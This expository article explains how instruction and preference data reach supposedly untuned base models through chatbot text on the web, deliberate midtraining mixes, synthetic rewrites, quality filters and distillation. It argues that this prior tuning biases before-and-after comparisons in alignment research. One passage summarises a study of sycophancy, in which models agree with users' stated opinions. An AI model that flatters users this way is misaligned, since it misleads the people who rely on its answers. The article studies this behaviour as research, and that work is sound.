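# Hidden instruction and preference tuning in base models as a confound in alignment research

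## What a base model is and why alignment research compares against it

A base model is a language model that its developer releases as the product of pretraining, the long first stage of training, with no declared tuning to make it act as an assistant. Companies tune base models further to make chatbots. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, compare the base model with the tuned one and attribute the difference to the tuning.

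Comparing against a base model shows what alignment training adds only if the base model has not already had some of the same kind of training, and many have. Developers now often mix instructions and model answers into the late part of pretraining, and web text contains chatbot output. A researcher who starts from such a model may credit a method with behaviour that was already there, or miss part of what the method adds. Statisticians call this earlier training a confound, a second possible cause that varies along with the one under study.

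### How developers make a language model

Pretraining comes first. The developer collects a very large corpus, mostly web pages, with books, academic papers and code, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training minimises the loss

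L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for a complete training run. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the final models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

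Midtraining comes next and is still next-token prediction, but on a smaller, selected mix of data. For Olmo 3, this mix was 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The model was then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to handle long documents. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that "midtraining" has no standard definition. They use it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than later tuning, in which specialised data is mixed with general text. This specialised data often includes instructions. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining "to lay groundwork for post-training", and released the resulting model as Olmo 3 Base.

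Post-training covers everything done to a base model after pretraining to shape its behaviour. It usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) explains that a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens marking the user's and assistant's turns, joins each pair into one sequence. The loss is the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but only the response tokens count towards it. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that early models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, while modern systems often use millions, many of them synthetic.

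Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to widen the gap in likelihood between the preferred response and the rejected one. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, unlike instruction tuning, preference tuning works on whole responses instead of single tokens and also shows the model what to avoid.

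In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer to, for instance, a math problem and sets the reward. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through instruction tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and RLVR, in that order. Developers can also skip the earlier steps and apply RLVR to a base model, as the Olmo team did for its RL-Zero variant.

### One prompt, two continuations

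OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT and compared it with GPT-3, the base model it was built on. In one example, OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests like it, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. InstructGPT gave an explanation that began, "People went to the moon".

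GPT-3's response was consistent with its training. A line like that prompt could well come from a list of similar lines, so a list was a plausible continuation. Chan and colleagues add that textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a pure text-completer may follow a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and a good account of why it is wrong. The training objective rewards plausible text, so correct answers appear only where they are also the likely continuation.

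### The subtraction behind the comparison

Write b for a base model, T(b) for the same model after tuning with method T, and s for a score on some behaviour. The standard inference is then

effect of T = s(T(b)) − s(b).

The base model is a natural baseline because post-training has often been a small part of training. OpenAI said that tuning InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining, and suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If tuning works this way, comparing the model before and after is the obvious way to see what changed.

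Researchers use this subtraction to support three kinds of claim. One is that a method works. OpenAI showed this for InstructGPT by reporting that its human raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters also preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 received a prefix meant to make it follow instructions, which is a fairer test because it removes some of the gap caused by prompt format alone. GPT-3 was about as clean as such baselines get, because it dates from 2020, before chatbot transcripts were common on the web.

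Another kind of claim is that one training method beats another. For example, OpenAI reported that raters also preferred InstructGPT to FLAN and T0, whose training data consisted mostly of academic language tasks. When two methods start from the same base model, s(b) cancels and the comparison reduces to s(T₁(b)) − s(T₂(b)). This protects only partly against a contaminated baseline, because a base model that has already learned most of what T₁ teaches still leaves T₁ little to add. When the two methods start from different base models, the s(b) terms don't cancel either.

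The last claim is that a behaviour does or does not come from post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. On average, the post-trained versions scored 0.34 lower on d′, which measures how well a judge separates two classes regardless of any bias towards one answer. For two of the models, the developers had released a checkpoint after every stage, so Laubrock could trace the change to supervised fine-tuning. Comparing checkpoints in this way gives much better evidence than comparing only the base and final models.

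*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion because the user has stated it. The researchers located a mechanism for it in instruction-tuned models, then found the same mechanism in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that post-training amplifies the mechanism but does not create it. That follows for the declared post-training, but it does not show that the mechanism grew out of ordinary human writing, because the base model may also have learned from AI assistants' text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that training on other models' output "cannot be excluded" for recent base models, including Llama, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean.

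Even if a base model had no hidden tuning, the subtraction would be hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues object that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt to answer, so its score s(b) can be low for reasons unrelated to ability. In that case, part of the measured gain from tuning reflects only that the model has started responding to the question.

### Two senses of "base"

The word "base" can describe a model's training objective or its training data. A model is base by objective if it was trained only on next-token prediction, and base by data if it learned only from text that nobody produced or selected to train assistants. The difference hardly mattered for GPT-3, but it matters for any model whose midtraining mix contains instructions, because that model is base by objective but not by data.

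After finding that some base models refuse harmful requests, researchers have disagreed about whether filtering the corpus or adding instruction data near the end of training still leaves a base model. One argued that the model has still learned to predict the next word on the internet, and that it matters little whether the instruction examples come early or late. Another agreed that the model learns to predict the next word but disputed that the text is the internet, because synthetic text and private collections of instruction examples are not a sample of the web.

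The objection about data is the stronger one for before-and-after experiments, because instruction tuning is itself next-token prediction. Without the chat template and the practice of computing loss only on response tokens, it differs from pretraining only in the text used. A definition based on the training objective would therefore count a model as a base model even if it had just finished a long pass over instructions and responses. This definition does exclude models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, whose objectives are different, but it allows any amount of training text written by such models.

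The two senses are easy to confuse. Chan and colleagues define base models as those without post-training, and elsewhere as models "pretrained on unlabeled corpora only". They also expect that pretraining data will not contain the special markers of a chat template. If a developer has included dialogues formatted with these markers, that expectation is wrong, and the model has already had some training in following an assistant marker with a successful answer.

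The American developer Arcee AI makes this distinction in its product names. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announces three checkpoints from one training run: a lightly tuned chat model, Preview, and two base models, TrueBase and Base. TrueBase dates from 10 trillion tokens into the run and has seen no instruction data. Base comes from the end of pretraining, at 17 trillion tokens. Its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, places it before "any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning", which describes the training stage but doesn't rule out instruction data in pretraining. According to the company, "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." Arcee has a commercial interest in distinguishing its product from its rivals', but its head of pretraining describes the same trend. Singh (2026), in the conference talk *The Base Model is Dead*, reports that examples in the style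 of supervised fine-tuning are moving earlier, into pretraining.

### Prior tuning as a matter of degree

A base model has had prior tuning if, before its release, it was trained on instruction data, preference data or text that exhibits the behaviour of aligned models. This tuning is hidden if the developer has not disclosed it or the researcher using the model has overlooked the disclosure. For example, Olmo 3 Base's prior tuning is publicly documented, but it counts as hidden in a study that assumes the model had none.

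Few recent base models have had no instruction or preference tuning, so it is more useful to ask how much they have had. Even TrueBase may have had some exposure. The dataset for the full Trinity run included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly made by models rephrasing other material. The two later phases of the run used only 7 trillion tokens in total, so if all the synthetic text was used once, more than a trillion tokens of it were in the phase that produced TrueBase. Rephrased web pages are not instructions, but they may carry an assistant's style.

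The effect of instruction data depends on more than its quantity. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that instruction data making up about 1% of training samples significantly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. Liu and colleagues found almost no effect from a larger share. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on a midtraining mix with 5% FLAN data, then fine-tuned them on four different datasets. The largest model's final loss on each dataset was within 0.002 of that of a control without the FLAN data. A mix with 12% worked mathematics, by contrast, cut the loss on grade-school mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851. These were small models, and loss is a crude measure of behaviour, so the survey may still be right about large ones. But across Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gain depended on how closely the midtraining data resembled the later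 tuning data. How much prior tuning matters therefore depends on the method under study. Data that heavily prepares a base model for a test of mathematics can leave it almost unprepared for a test of politeness.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 56 released base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. At equal pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data, and both gaps shrank to half a point. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material. Someone evaluating that fine-tuning as a new method would therefore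 have judged it much more effective on the older models than on the newer ones.

### What prior tuning is not

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes that a better score may reflect either the ability the test is meant to measure or memorisation of the test. Prior tuning can occur without any test items. A model can learn to respond like an assistant from dialogues that share no sentences with any benchmark, so deleting every test question from the corpus does not remove those dialogues.

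Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes memorised answers from practice with multiple-choice questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by its likelihood as a continuation. They had a large advantage when the same questions were presented as multiple choice, with all the options listed. Practice with multiple-choice questions would explain this difference, since it would help only in the second format, while memorised answers should have helped in both.

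*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the term task contamination for a case between the two, in which a benchmark's training examples, but not its test items, appear in pretraining data. A model that has seen three problems of a type may have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen ten thousand can solve the next by pattern completion. When the training examples are written as instructions and responses, they are also prior tuning, which is one reason the two problems often occur in the same model.

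Forums, textbooks and lists of frequently asked questions are full of questions and answers that people wrote for other people. A model trained only on such text will sometimes answer a question, so an answer from a base model does not prove prior tuning. This text belongs in the baseline, because researchers want the baseline to reflect what a model learns from human writing. Human text that developers have altered is harder to classify. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the makers of StableLM 2 reworked some of their pretraining datasets to look more like question answering. The content may be human, but the developers chose its form with the later task in mind, so it counts as prior tuning, though towards the low end of the scale.

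## How instruction and preference data get into base models

Instruction and preference data reach base models by six routes: chatbot output on the web, instruction data that developers add on purpose, text that aligned models write or rewrite, filters that determine which text stays in the corpus, distillation from a larger model, and undisclosed tuning by the developer. The routes differ in what a model can learn from them and in how visible they are to outsiders.

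### Chatbot output on the web

People paste chatbot answers into forums, blogs and question-and-answer sites, and web crawlers collect those pages. Training on a page that shows a question followed by a chatbot's answer is almost the same as instruction tuning. Even if the page shows only the answer, a model can still learn the assistant's tone and layout.

DeepSeek has described this happening to its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained the model on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. However, it noticed that "some web pages contain a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have acquired knowledge indirectly. The company also describes all the data in the final phase of pretraining as "naturally occurring", evidently meaning that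 the text came from a web crawl, not that people wrote it.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no instruction tuning in between. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the researchers report that it developed habits such as checking its own work without being taught them. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* raises the possibility that V3-Base was already good at guessing answers partly because its web data contained other models' output.

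Press reports had accused DeepSeek of deliberately training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company told the paper's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, but accepted that its base model, V3-Base, would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was online. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, thought that, given other laboratories' replications, copying wasn't needed to explain R1. This is a reasonable answer to the accusation, but it doesn't show how much chatbot text on the web influenced V3-Base. A replication that starts from another base model trained on recent web pages has the same problem.

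Outsiders cannot measure how much chatbot text the model was exposed to. The phrase "a significant number" does not specify a share of the corpus, and Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing its data acquisition methods, main public datasets or crawler. DeepSeek may not know the share either, because web pages seldom label chatbot text.

Developers can try to remove such text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company now filters "batched auto-generated and templated content" out of its web data to prevent model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on other models' output. A filter like this should catch sites that publish machine-written pages in bulk, but it is less likely to catch a single chatbot answer pasted into a forum thread. DeepSeek also built the V4 corpus on the V3 data, so some of the pages it described earlier may still be there.

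### Instruction data that developers add on purpose

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) states that Alibaba's Qwen team included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in pretraining to improve instruction following and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. It adds that earlier Qwen models had similar data. Qwen2's base models have therefore had prior tuning, but the report does not give the quantity, source or format of the data, or disclose whether people or models wrote the answers. The corpus had 7 trillion tokens for most of the models, so even 0.1% would be 7 billion tokens.

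The practice has since spread. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) described instruction tuning during pretraining as "becoming common". Some of its experiments used an early OLMo model because the model's developers had not intentionally included instruction tuning in pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* finds that a growing number of mainstream models include instruction data in midtraining.

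A small share of instruction data may have effects that appear only in later training, so a test of the base model alone could miss them. *OctoThinker* (2025) midtrained models on 89% web text, 10% worked questions and answers, and 1% instruction data, then applied reinforcement learning. With short worked answers, models given the instruction data outperformed those without it only after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and with long worked answers, after 150 steps.

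Midtraining can also teach a model to act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and other leading coding models went through midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic and other long material. Ordinary pretraining corpora contain almost no records of agents at work, so a base model that behaves competently as an agent more likely learned to do so from midtraining than from the web.

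### What went into Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is the clearest example of deliberate inclusion because Ettinger and colleagues published its full midtraining mix. The mix's 100 billion tokens break down by type as follows.

| Type of data | Tokens (billions) | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 | 27% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 | 19% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 | 14% |
| Code from repositories | 10.0 | 10% |
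| Synthetic Python code | 10.0 | 10% |
| Thinking traces | 8.3 | 8% |
| Instruction data | 6.1 | 6% |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 | 5% |

The instruction data came from Flan, which recasts academic language tasks as instructions, and Tülu 3, a set of conversations made for instruction tuning. Flan supplied 5 billion tokens and Tülu 3 supplied 1.1 billion. The Tülu 3 tokens were only 1.1% of the mix, but they contained 1.45 million examples, over a hundred times the number of demonstrations OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The team also put back examples that the makers of Tülu 3 had created and then dropped from their final dataset.

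The team prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to produce thinking traces, which are written-out reasoning that leads to an answer, for two new datasets. One covers tasks such as debugging a program or reconstructing a problem from its answer. The other has puzzles whose answers a Python program can check, and the team kept only the traces that reached a correct answer. Most of the other traces came from existing collections, including output from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ.

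Instructions and thinking traces make up about 14% of the mix. Olmo 3 Base was trained on some of this material again in the final long-context stage, where two-thirds of the tokens came from the same mix. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that share was 33 billion tokens, of which nearly 5 billion would be instructions and traces if the team sampled evenly.

The Olmo 3 team also chose the midtraining mix partly by how well it prepared a model for post-training. After each major round of changes, the team midtrained a model on the candidate mix and scored it before and after instruction tuning. Olmo 3 Base is an unusual baseline for studying what tuning can do by itself, because the team selected it partly for how well tuning works on it.

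### What the Olmo experiments found

To measure what the instructions and traces contributed, Ettinger and colleagues midtrained one model on an intermediate version of the mix and another on the same mix without them, using the same total number of tokens for both. Before any post-training, the model trained with the data averaged 50.7 on their benchmarks for base models, and the model trained without it averaged 48.8. The data improved scores in every category, most of all in mathematics, where the score rose from 43.1 to 48.7.

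The team removed instructions and thinking traces together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the 1.9-point difference. The benchmarks measure knowledge, mathematics and coding, so they provide no evidence about politeness, refusal or other behaviour that alignment researchers study.

Benchmark contamination may also account for part of the gain. The team made the intermediate mix before searching its data for test questions. It later found many of them in Flan, sometimes as complete validation or test sets. Removing the overlap from the final mix lowered scores substantially on some benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test. On the mathematics test GSM8K, however, the model did slightly better without the leaked questions. The makers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing, and the Olmo team relays their explanation that the leaked questions were in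 a different format from the test.

Another experiment concerned the special tokens in chat templates. The team midtrained small test runs on the Tülu 3 conversations in three formats:

| Format of the conversations | GSM8K | CruxEval (code) |
|---|---|---|
| No template or special tokens | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Template written in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

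The model had learned to produce the special tokens in its answers, and these mostly broke the program that extracts the result, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that it had forgotten arithmetic. The version with ordinary text did nearly as well as the one with no template, so the problem was the tokens themselves, which had not appeared in pretraining. The team dropped the template and separated the turns with blank lines.

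Leaving out chat markers makes the prior tuning harder to spot. A base model that emits these markers has probably trained on chat data, but Olmo 3 Base trained on more than a million conversations without them. If the data had not been published, an outsider checking for markers would have found no sign of those conversations.

### Text that aligned models write or rewrite

Developers also use chatbots to produce ordinary training text. The chatbot may write the text from scratch, or rewrite a page written by a person to make it clearer or turn it into an exercise. This text need not contain instructions, so a developer can truthfully report that a corpus has no instruction data even when a chatbot wrote much of it.

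Synthetic sources make up about 58% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, compared with the 14% that consists of instructions and traces. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, and had Qwen2.5 32B Instruct write reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. They also had Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages, which added billions of tokens to the corpus. A similar dataset already existed, but Meta's Llama models had written it and its licence was too restrictive, so the team used the same prompt with Qwen3.

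Rewriting can teach both a style and a task format. The Reddit questions give a model practice at multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer base models have their advantage in this format. In a 10-billion-token test, replacing half the web text with these questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8, but scores on two mathematics tests fell slightly. The gain therefore looks more like the result of practice at a particular kind of question than a general improvement.

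Outsiders can usually learn less than this. The Qwen team states in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that it used Qwen models to "synthesize high-quality pre-training data", but does not specify whether these were base or chat models, what prompts they received, or how much of the corpus they wrote. Even when a developer discloses the total volume, as Arcee AI does with 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity, outsiders cannot tell from that figure how much assistant behaviour the text contains.

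### How preference data arrives indirectly

Comparisons between responses do not fit naturally into a corpus for next-token prediction, but preference data can still affect a base model whose corpus includes text written by a preference-tuned model.

RLHF tries to raise the reward r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point π₀. The ideal solution to this problem is

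π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, preference tuning takes the original probabilities and makes each response more or less likely according to its reward. DPO aims at the same solution by a different method. Actual training only approximates it.

Suppose that the original model was equally likely to give a blunt or a courteous answer, and that tuning on raters' preferences makes the courteous answer nine times as likely as the blunt one. The tuned model is then courteous 90% of the time. If people post its answers on the web, or a developer adds them to a corpus, 90% of those answers will be courteous too. A new model that learns to predict this text will learn the same proportion, and so acquire the raters' preference without being trained on any of their comparisons.

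In practice the new model acquires only part of the preference. Its corpus also contains blunt human answers, so it has to learn which contexts each kind appears in, and it may answer courteously only when a prompt looks like the start of a chatbot exchange. The same base model can therefore seem tuned in an experiment whose prompts resemble requests for help, but not in one whose prompts resemble a novel.

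Selecting training data also introduces preferences. If a developer generates several responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, the resulting data contains more of the traits that the reward model favors. Filtering existing web pages likewise produces data with more of the traits that the filter selects for.

### Filters that select the text

Filtering changes the corpus from a distribution p(x) to one proportional to p(x) · w(x), where w(x) is the chance that the filter keeps document x. This changes how often each kind of text appears in the training data without adding new text.

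Safety filters remove text that developers consider harmful. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the Gemma team at Google DeepMind filtered its pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The team reused the combination of simple rules and classifiers from *Gemma* (2024). *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same aim. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers of Beam, a model from late 2026, also filtered sexual content and personal data out of its pretraining corpus.

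Such a filter can make a base model less likely to produce abuse or to know how to make something dangerous. It doesn't directly teach the model to refuse, since removing a page of insults adds no example of an assistant declining a request. If a base model doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question, filtering may be the reason, but if it apologizes, it must have learned to do so from text that stayed in the corpus. A list of banned words can bias the same comparisons as prior tuning, though it isn't tuning itself, by making an untuned model look safer than the web text it was trained on.

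Quality filters are more closely connected to instruction data. DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open web corpus from 2024, contains the top tenth of pages as scored by a classifier. The classifier was trained with ordinary web pages as the contrast to two sources of good text. These were OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by GPT-4, and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms.

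If q(x) is the distribution of the good examples and p(x) that of ordinary pages, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the score

s(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + p(x)).

The top-scoring pages have the highest ratio of q to p, meaning they are the most typical of instruction data compared with the rest of the web. Even if people wrote all of these pages, selecting them shifts the corpus towards explanation and direct answers. The filter probably also favours pages that contain pasted chatbot answers, because these resemble instruction data, so it could concentrate the chatbot text already on the web.

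Some developers also repeat high-scoring pages. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on up to seven copies of its highest-quality web text and discarded the lowest-scoring pages. They chose the mix of topics through experiments on the DCLM corpus, expecting the results to carry over to their own data.

Outsiders can check this kind of filter only if the developer publishes the classifier or its training examples. "We removed low-quality data" could describe anything from deleting broken pages to selecting text that resembles GPT-4's. The Qwen team says it used Qwen models to help filter the Qwen2 corpus, but not which versions it used or what the filtering criteria were.

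### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) assigns to each possible next token. *Gemma 2* gives the loss for one position as

− Σₓ P_T(x | x_c) log P_S(x | x_c),

where x_c is the preceding text, P_T the teacher's probabilities, P_S the student's, and the sum runs over every possible next token x. In ordinary pretraining, the only target is the token that actually came next.

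Distillation from a tuned teacher could pass on an assistant's habits even if the corpus contained no assistant text. Suppose a student is trained to predict what follows a question in an old forum thread. Ordinary training would reward it for predicting the next human comment, perhaps a joke. A teacher tuned as a chatbot might instead put much of its probability on words that begin a helpful answer, and the student would learn to do the same. Filtering the corpus wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant's behaviour is in the teacher's probabilities, which the student is trained to match.

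The Gemma team trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models by distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities, and trained the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch. The Gemma 2 report does not specify whether the teacher was a base model or a tuned one. A remark about distilling "from 27B to 9B" suggests that the 27-billion-parameter model was the teacher for the 9-billion one. In describing instruction tuning, the report also uses "the teacher" for a larger model that writes responses to prompts, without specifying whether this is the same model. The most natural reading is that the teacher used in pretraining was untuned, but the report doesn't confirm this.

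When the Gemma 2 team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, it averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without a teacher and 67.7 with one. The distilled Gemma 2 models also aren't base models if the term is defined by training objective, because distillation replaced next-token prediction. Since not all three sizes were distilled, researchers who compare tuning across them are varying the kind of pretraining as well as the size.

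*Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes distillation for the Gemma 3 models too, with 256 candidate tokens sampled at each position in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. Meta similarly used the outputs of larger Llama 3.1 models as targets when pretraining the two smallest Llama 3.2 text models. Again, knowing the teachers' model family is not enough to tell whether they had been post-trained.

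### Checkpoints tuned without disclosure

A developer could also tune a model and release it as a base model without disclosing the tuning. This is the only one of the six routes by which preference comparisons could enter directly, through DPO or RLHF. In the other five, preferences reach the model only through text or a teacher model's probabilities.

There is little direct evidence that instruction and preference data get into base models. The closest is a claim in the model card for Arcee AI's instruction-free checkpoint, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, that most base releases include "instruction data, annealed training dynamics, or early alignment stages". The card names no models and defines none of these terms. "Early alignment stages" might mean preference tuning, or only the use of selected dialogues near the end of pretraining.

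Researchers have misjudged a model's training before, as with OpenAI's text-davinci-002. A supposed base model that refuses requests or calls itself an assistant may have had undisclosed tuning, but it could also have learned the behaviour from chatbot text on the web or in midtraining data. Outsiders usually can't tell which explanation is correct.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Disclosure is getting worse in many model families. *What Carries Forward* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 requirements for describing pretraining. Releases that came with training data and code met an average of 16.07 requirements, while those that offered little beyond the model's weights met 5.19. Between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

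Documentation is weakest in the areas that matter most for finding prior tuning. Of the 27 releases without open data and code, only five adequately described how the developer had acquired its data, and none gave the mix of domains. A low score means that a researcher can't use the documentation to rule out instruction data, not that the developer used it.

DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for its early models to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* illustrates a score of 3. It describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens in broad categories such as web pages, code and long documents, and mentions adding "agentic data" during midtraining, but does not say how much was added or who or what produced it. DeepSeek disclosed more about V3-Base, but only in the supplement to a journal article, after referees had asked.

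A researcher who needs to know what a base model was trained on may have to give up studying the largest ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi as the makers of the largest open-weight models, while Olmo, which is better documented, is among the smaller ones.

Some models have no public base version. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba released a base version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 but not of Qwen3 32B. Researchers studying how post-training changed the 32-billion-parameter model must therefore use a smaller model from the same family or another developer's model as the baseline, and either choice introduces further differences in training data.

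## How prior tuning biases a comparison of methods

Prior tuning introduces a different bias depending on whether a researcher compares one model before and after tuning, two methods on different base models, or two methods on the same base model.

Let Y(m, e) be the score of a base model with prior tuning e after training with method m, averaged over repeated runs. A clean base has had no prior tuning (e = 0), and an exposed base is identical except that it has had a particular amount of prior tuning (e = 1). When no method has been applied, m = none.

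The following numbers are invented. Suppose researchers want a model to refuse harmful requests, and they try methods A and B on both bases. The refusal rates are:

| | Clean base | Exposed base |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 10% | 45% |
| Method A | 60% | 85% |
| Method B | 70% | 80% |

B is better by 10 percentage points on the clean base, and A is better by 5 on the exposed one.

### One model before and after tuning

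On an exposed base, the measured gain is Y(m,1) − Y(none,1). If the question is what the method adds to a clean base, the error is

[Y(m,1) − Y(none,1)] − [Y(m,0) − Y(none,0)] = [Y(m,1) − Y(m,0)] − [Y(none,1) − Y(none,0)].

The right-hand side is how much prior tuning raises the tuned model's score minus how much it raises the base model's. In the example, prior tuning adds 25 points to A's score and 35 to the base model's. A study on the exposed base would therefore report a gain of 40 points for A, when the gain on a clean base is 50. For B it would report 35 instead of 60.

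The error can also go the other way, because prior tuning may barely change the base model's score and still make later tuning work better. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on corpora in which a fifth of the text was reasoning data in question-and-answer form. One model had a large, varied collection of this data, and another had the same collection plus 1.2 million carefully selected worked solutions. Both averaged 64.1 as base models. After identical instruction tuning on the worked solutions, the first averaged 46.7 on a harder set of tests and the second averaged 51.0. A researcher therefore can't establish that two base models are equally free of prior tuning by matching their scores.

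A cruder mistake is to subtract an older, clean model's score from a newly tuned model's score. In the example, Y(A,1) − Y(none,0) is 75 points, but A adds only 50 points on a clean base. The other 25 come from prior tuning.

Before-and-after gaps are also hard to compare across generations of models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how well models predict human behaviour. Post-trained models did worse than their base models, and the gap widened over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen. If newer base models had simply become more like chatbots, the gap should have narrowed, so prior tuning alone is a poor explanation. But the base models had also become better at the task, and Alibaba had presumably changed its post-training, so the result doesn't show which change widened the gap.

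### Two methods on different base models

When a researcher tests A on an exposed base and B on a clean one, the measured difference has two parts:

Y(A,1) − Y(B,0) = [Y(A,0) − Y(B,0)] + [Y(A,1) − Y(A,0)].

The first bracket is the method effect on a clean base, and the second is the exposure effect, the change in A's score due to prior tuning. In the example, 85 − 70 = −10 + 25, so A appears to lead by 15 points although it is 10 points worse on the clean base. Swapping the bases gives B a lead of 20 points, so the method that gets the exposed base wins either way.

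Ranking algorithms by their published scores can mislead readers even when every study is sound. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, points out that papers introducing new algorithms use different base models, datasets and tests. Such a ranking therefore mixes the effects of the algorithms with the effects of any instruction or preference data the base models had already seen.

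The effect of prior exposure can be much larger than the differences between methods. Akter and colleagues gave all their models the same instruction tuning. Those pretrained with reasoning data then averaged 35.9, against 26.6 for a control pretrained without it. After reinforcement learning, the best exposed model averaged 56.7 and the control 37.9. The gap clearly persisted, but the two stages used different tests, so these figures don't show that it grew. Li, by contrast, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 DPO variants, five times each, and found no variant significantly better than standard DPO. Akter and colleagues used a large amount of prior tuning, about 200 billion tokens, but even a much smaller exposure effect could hide differences as small as those among the DPO variants.

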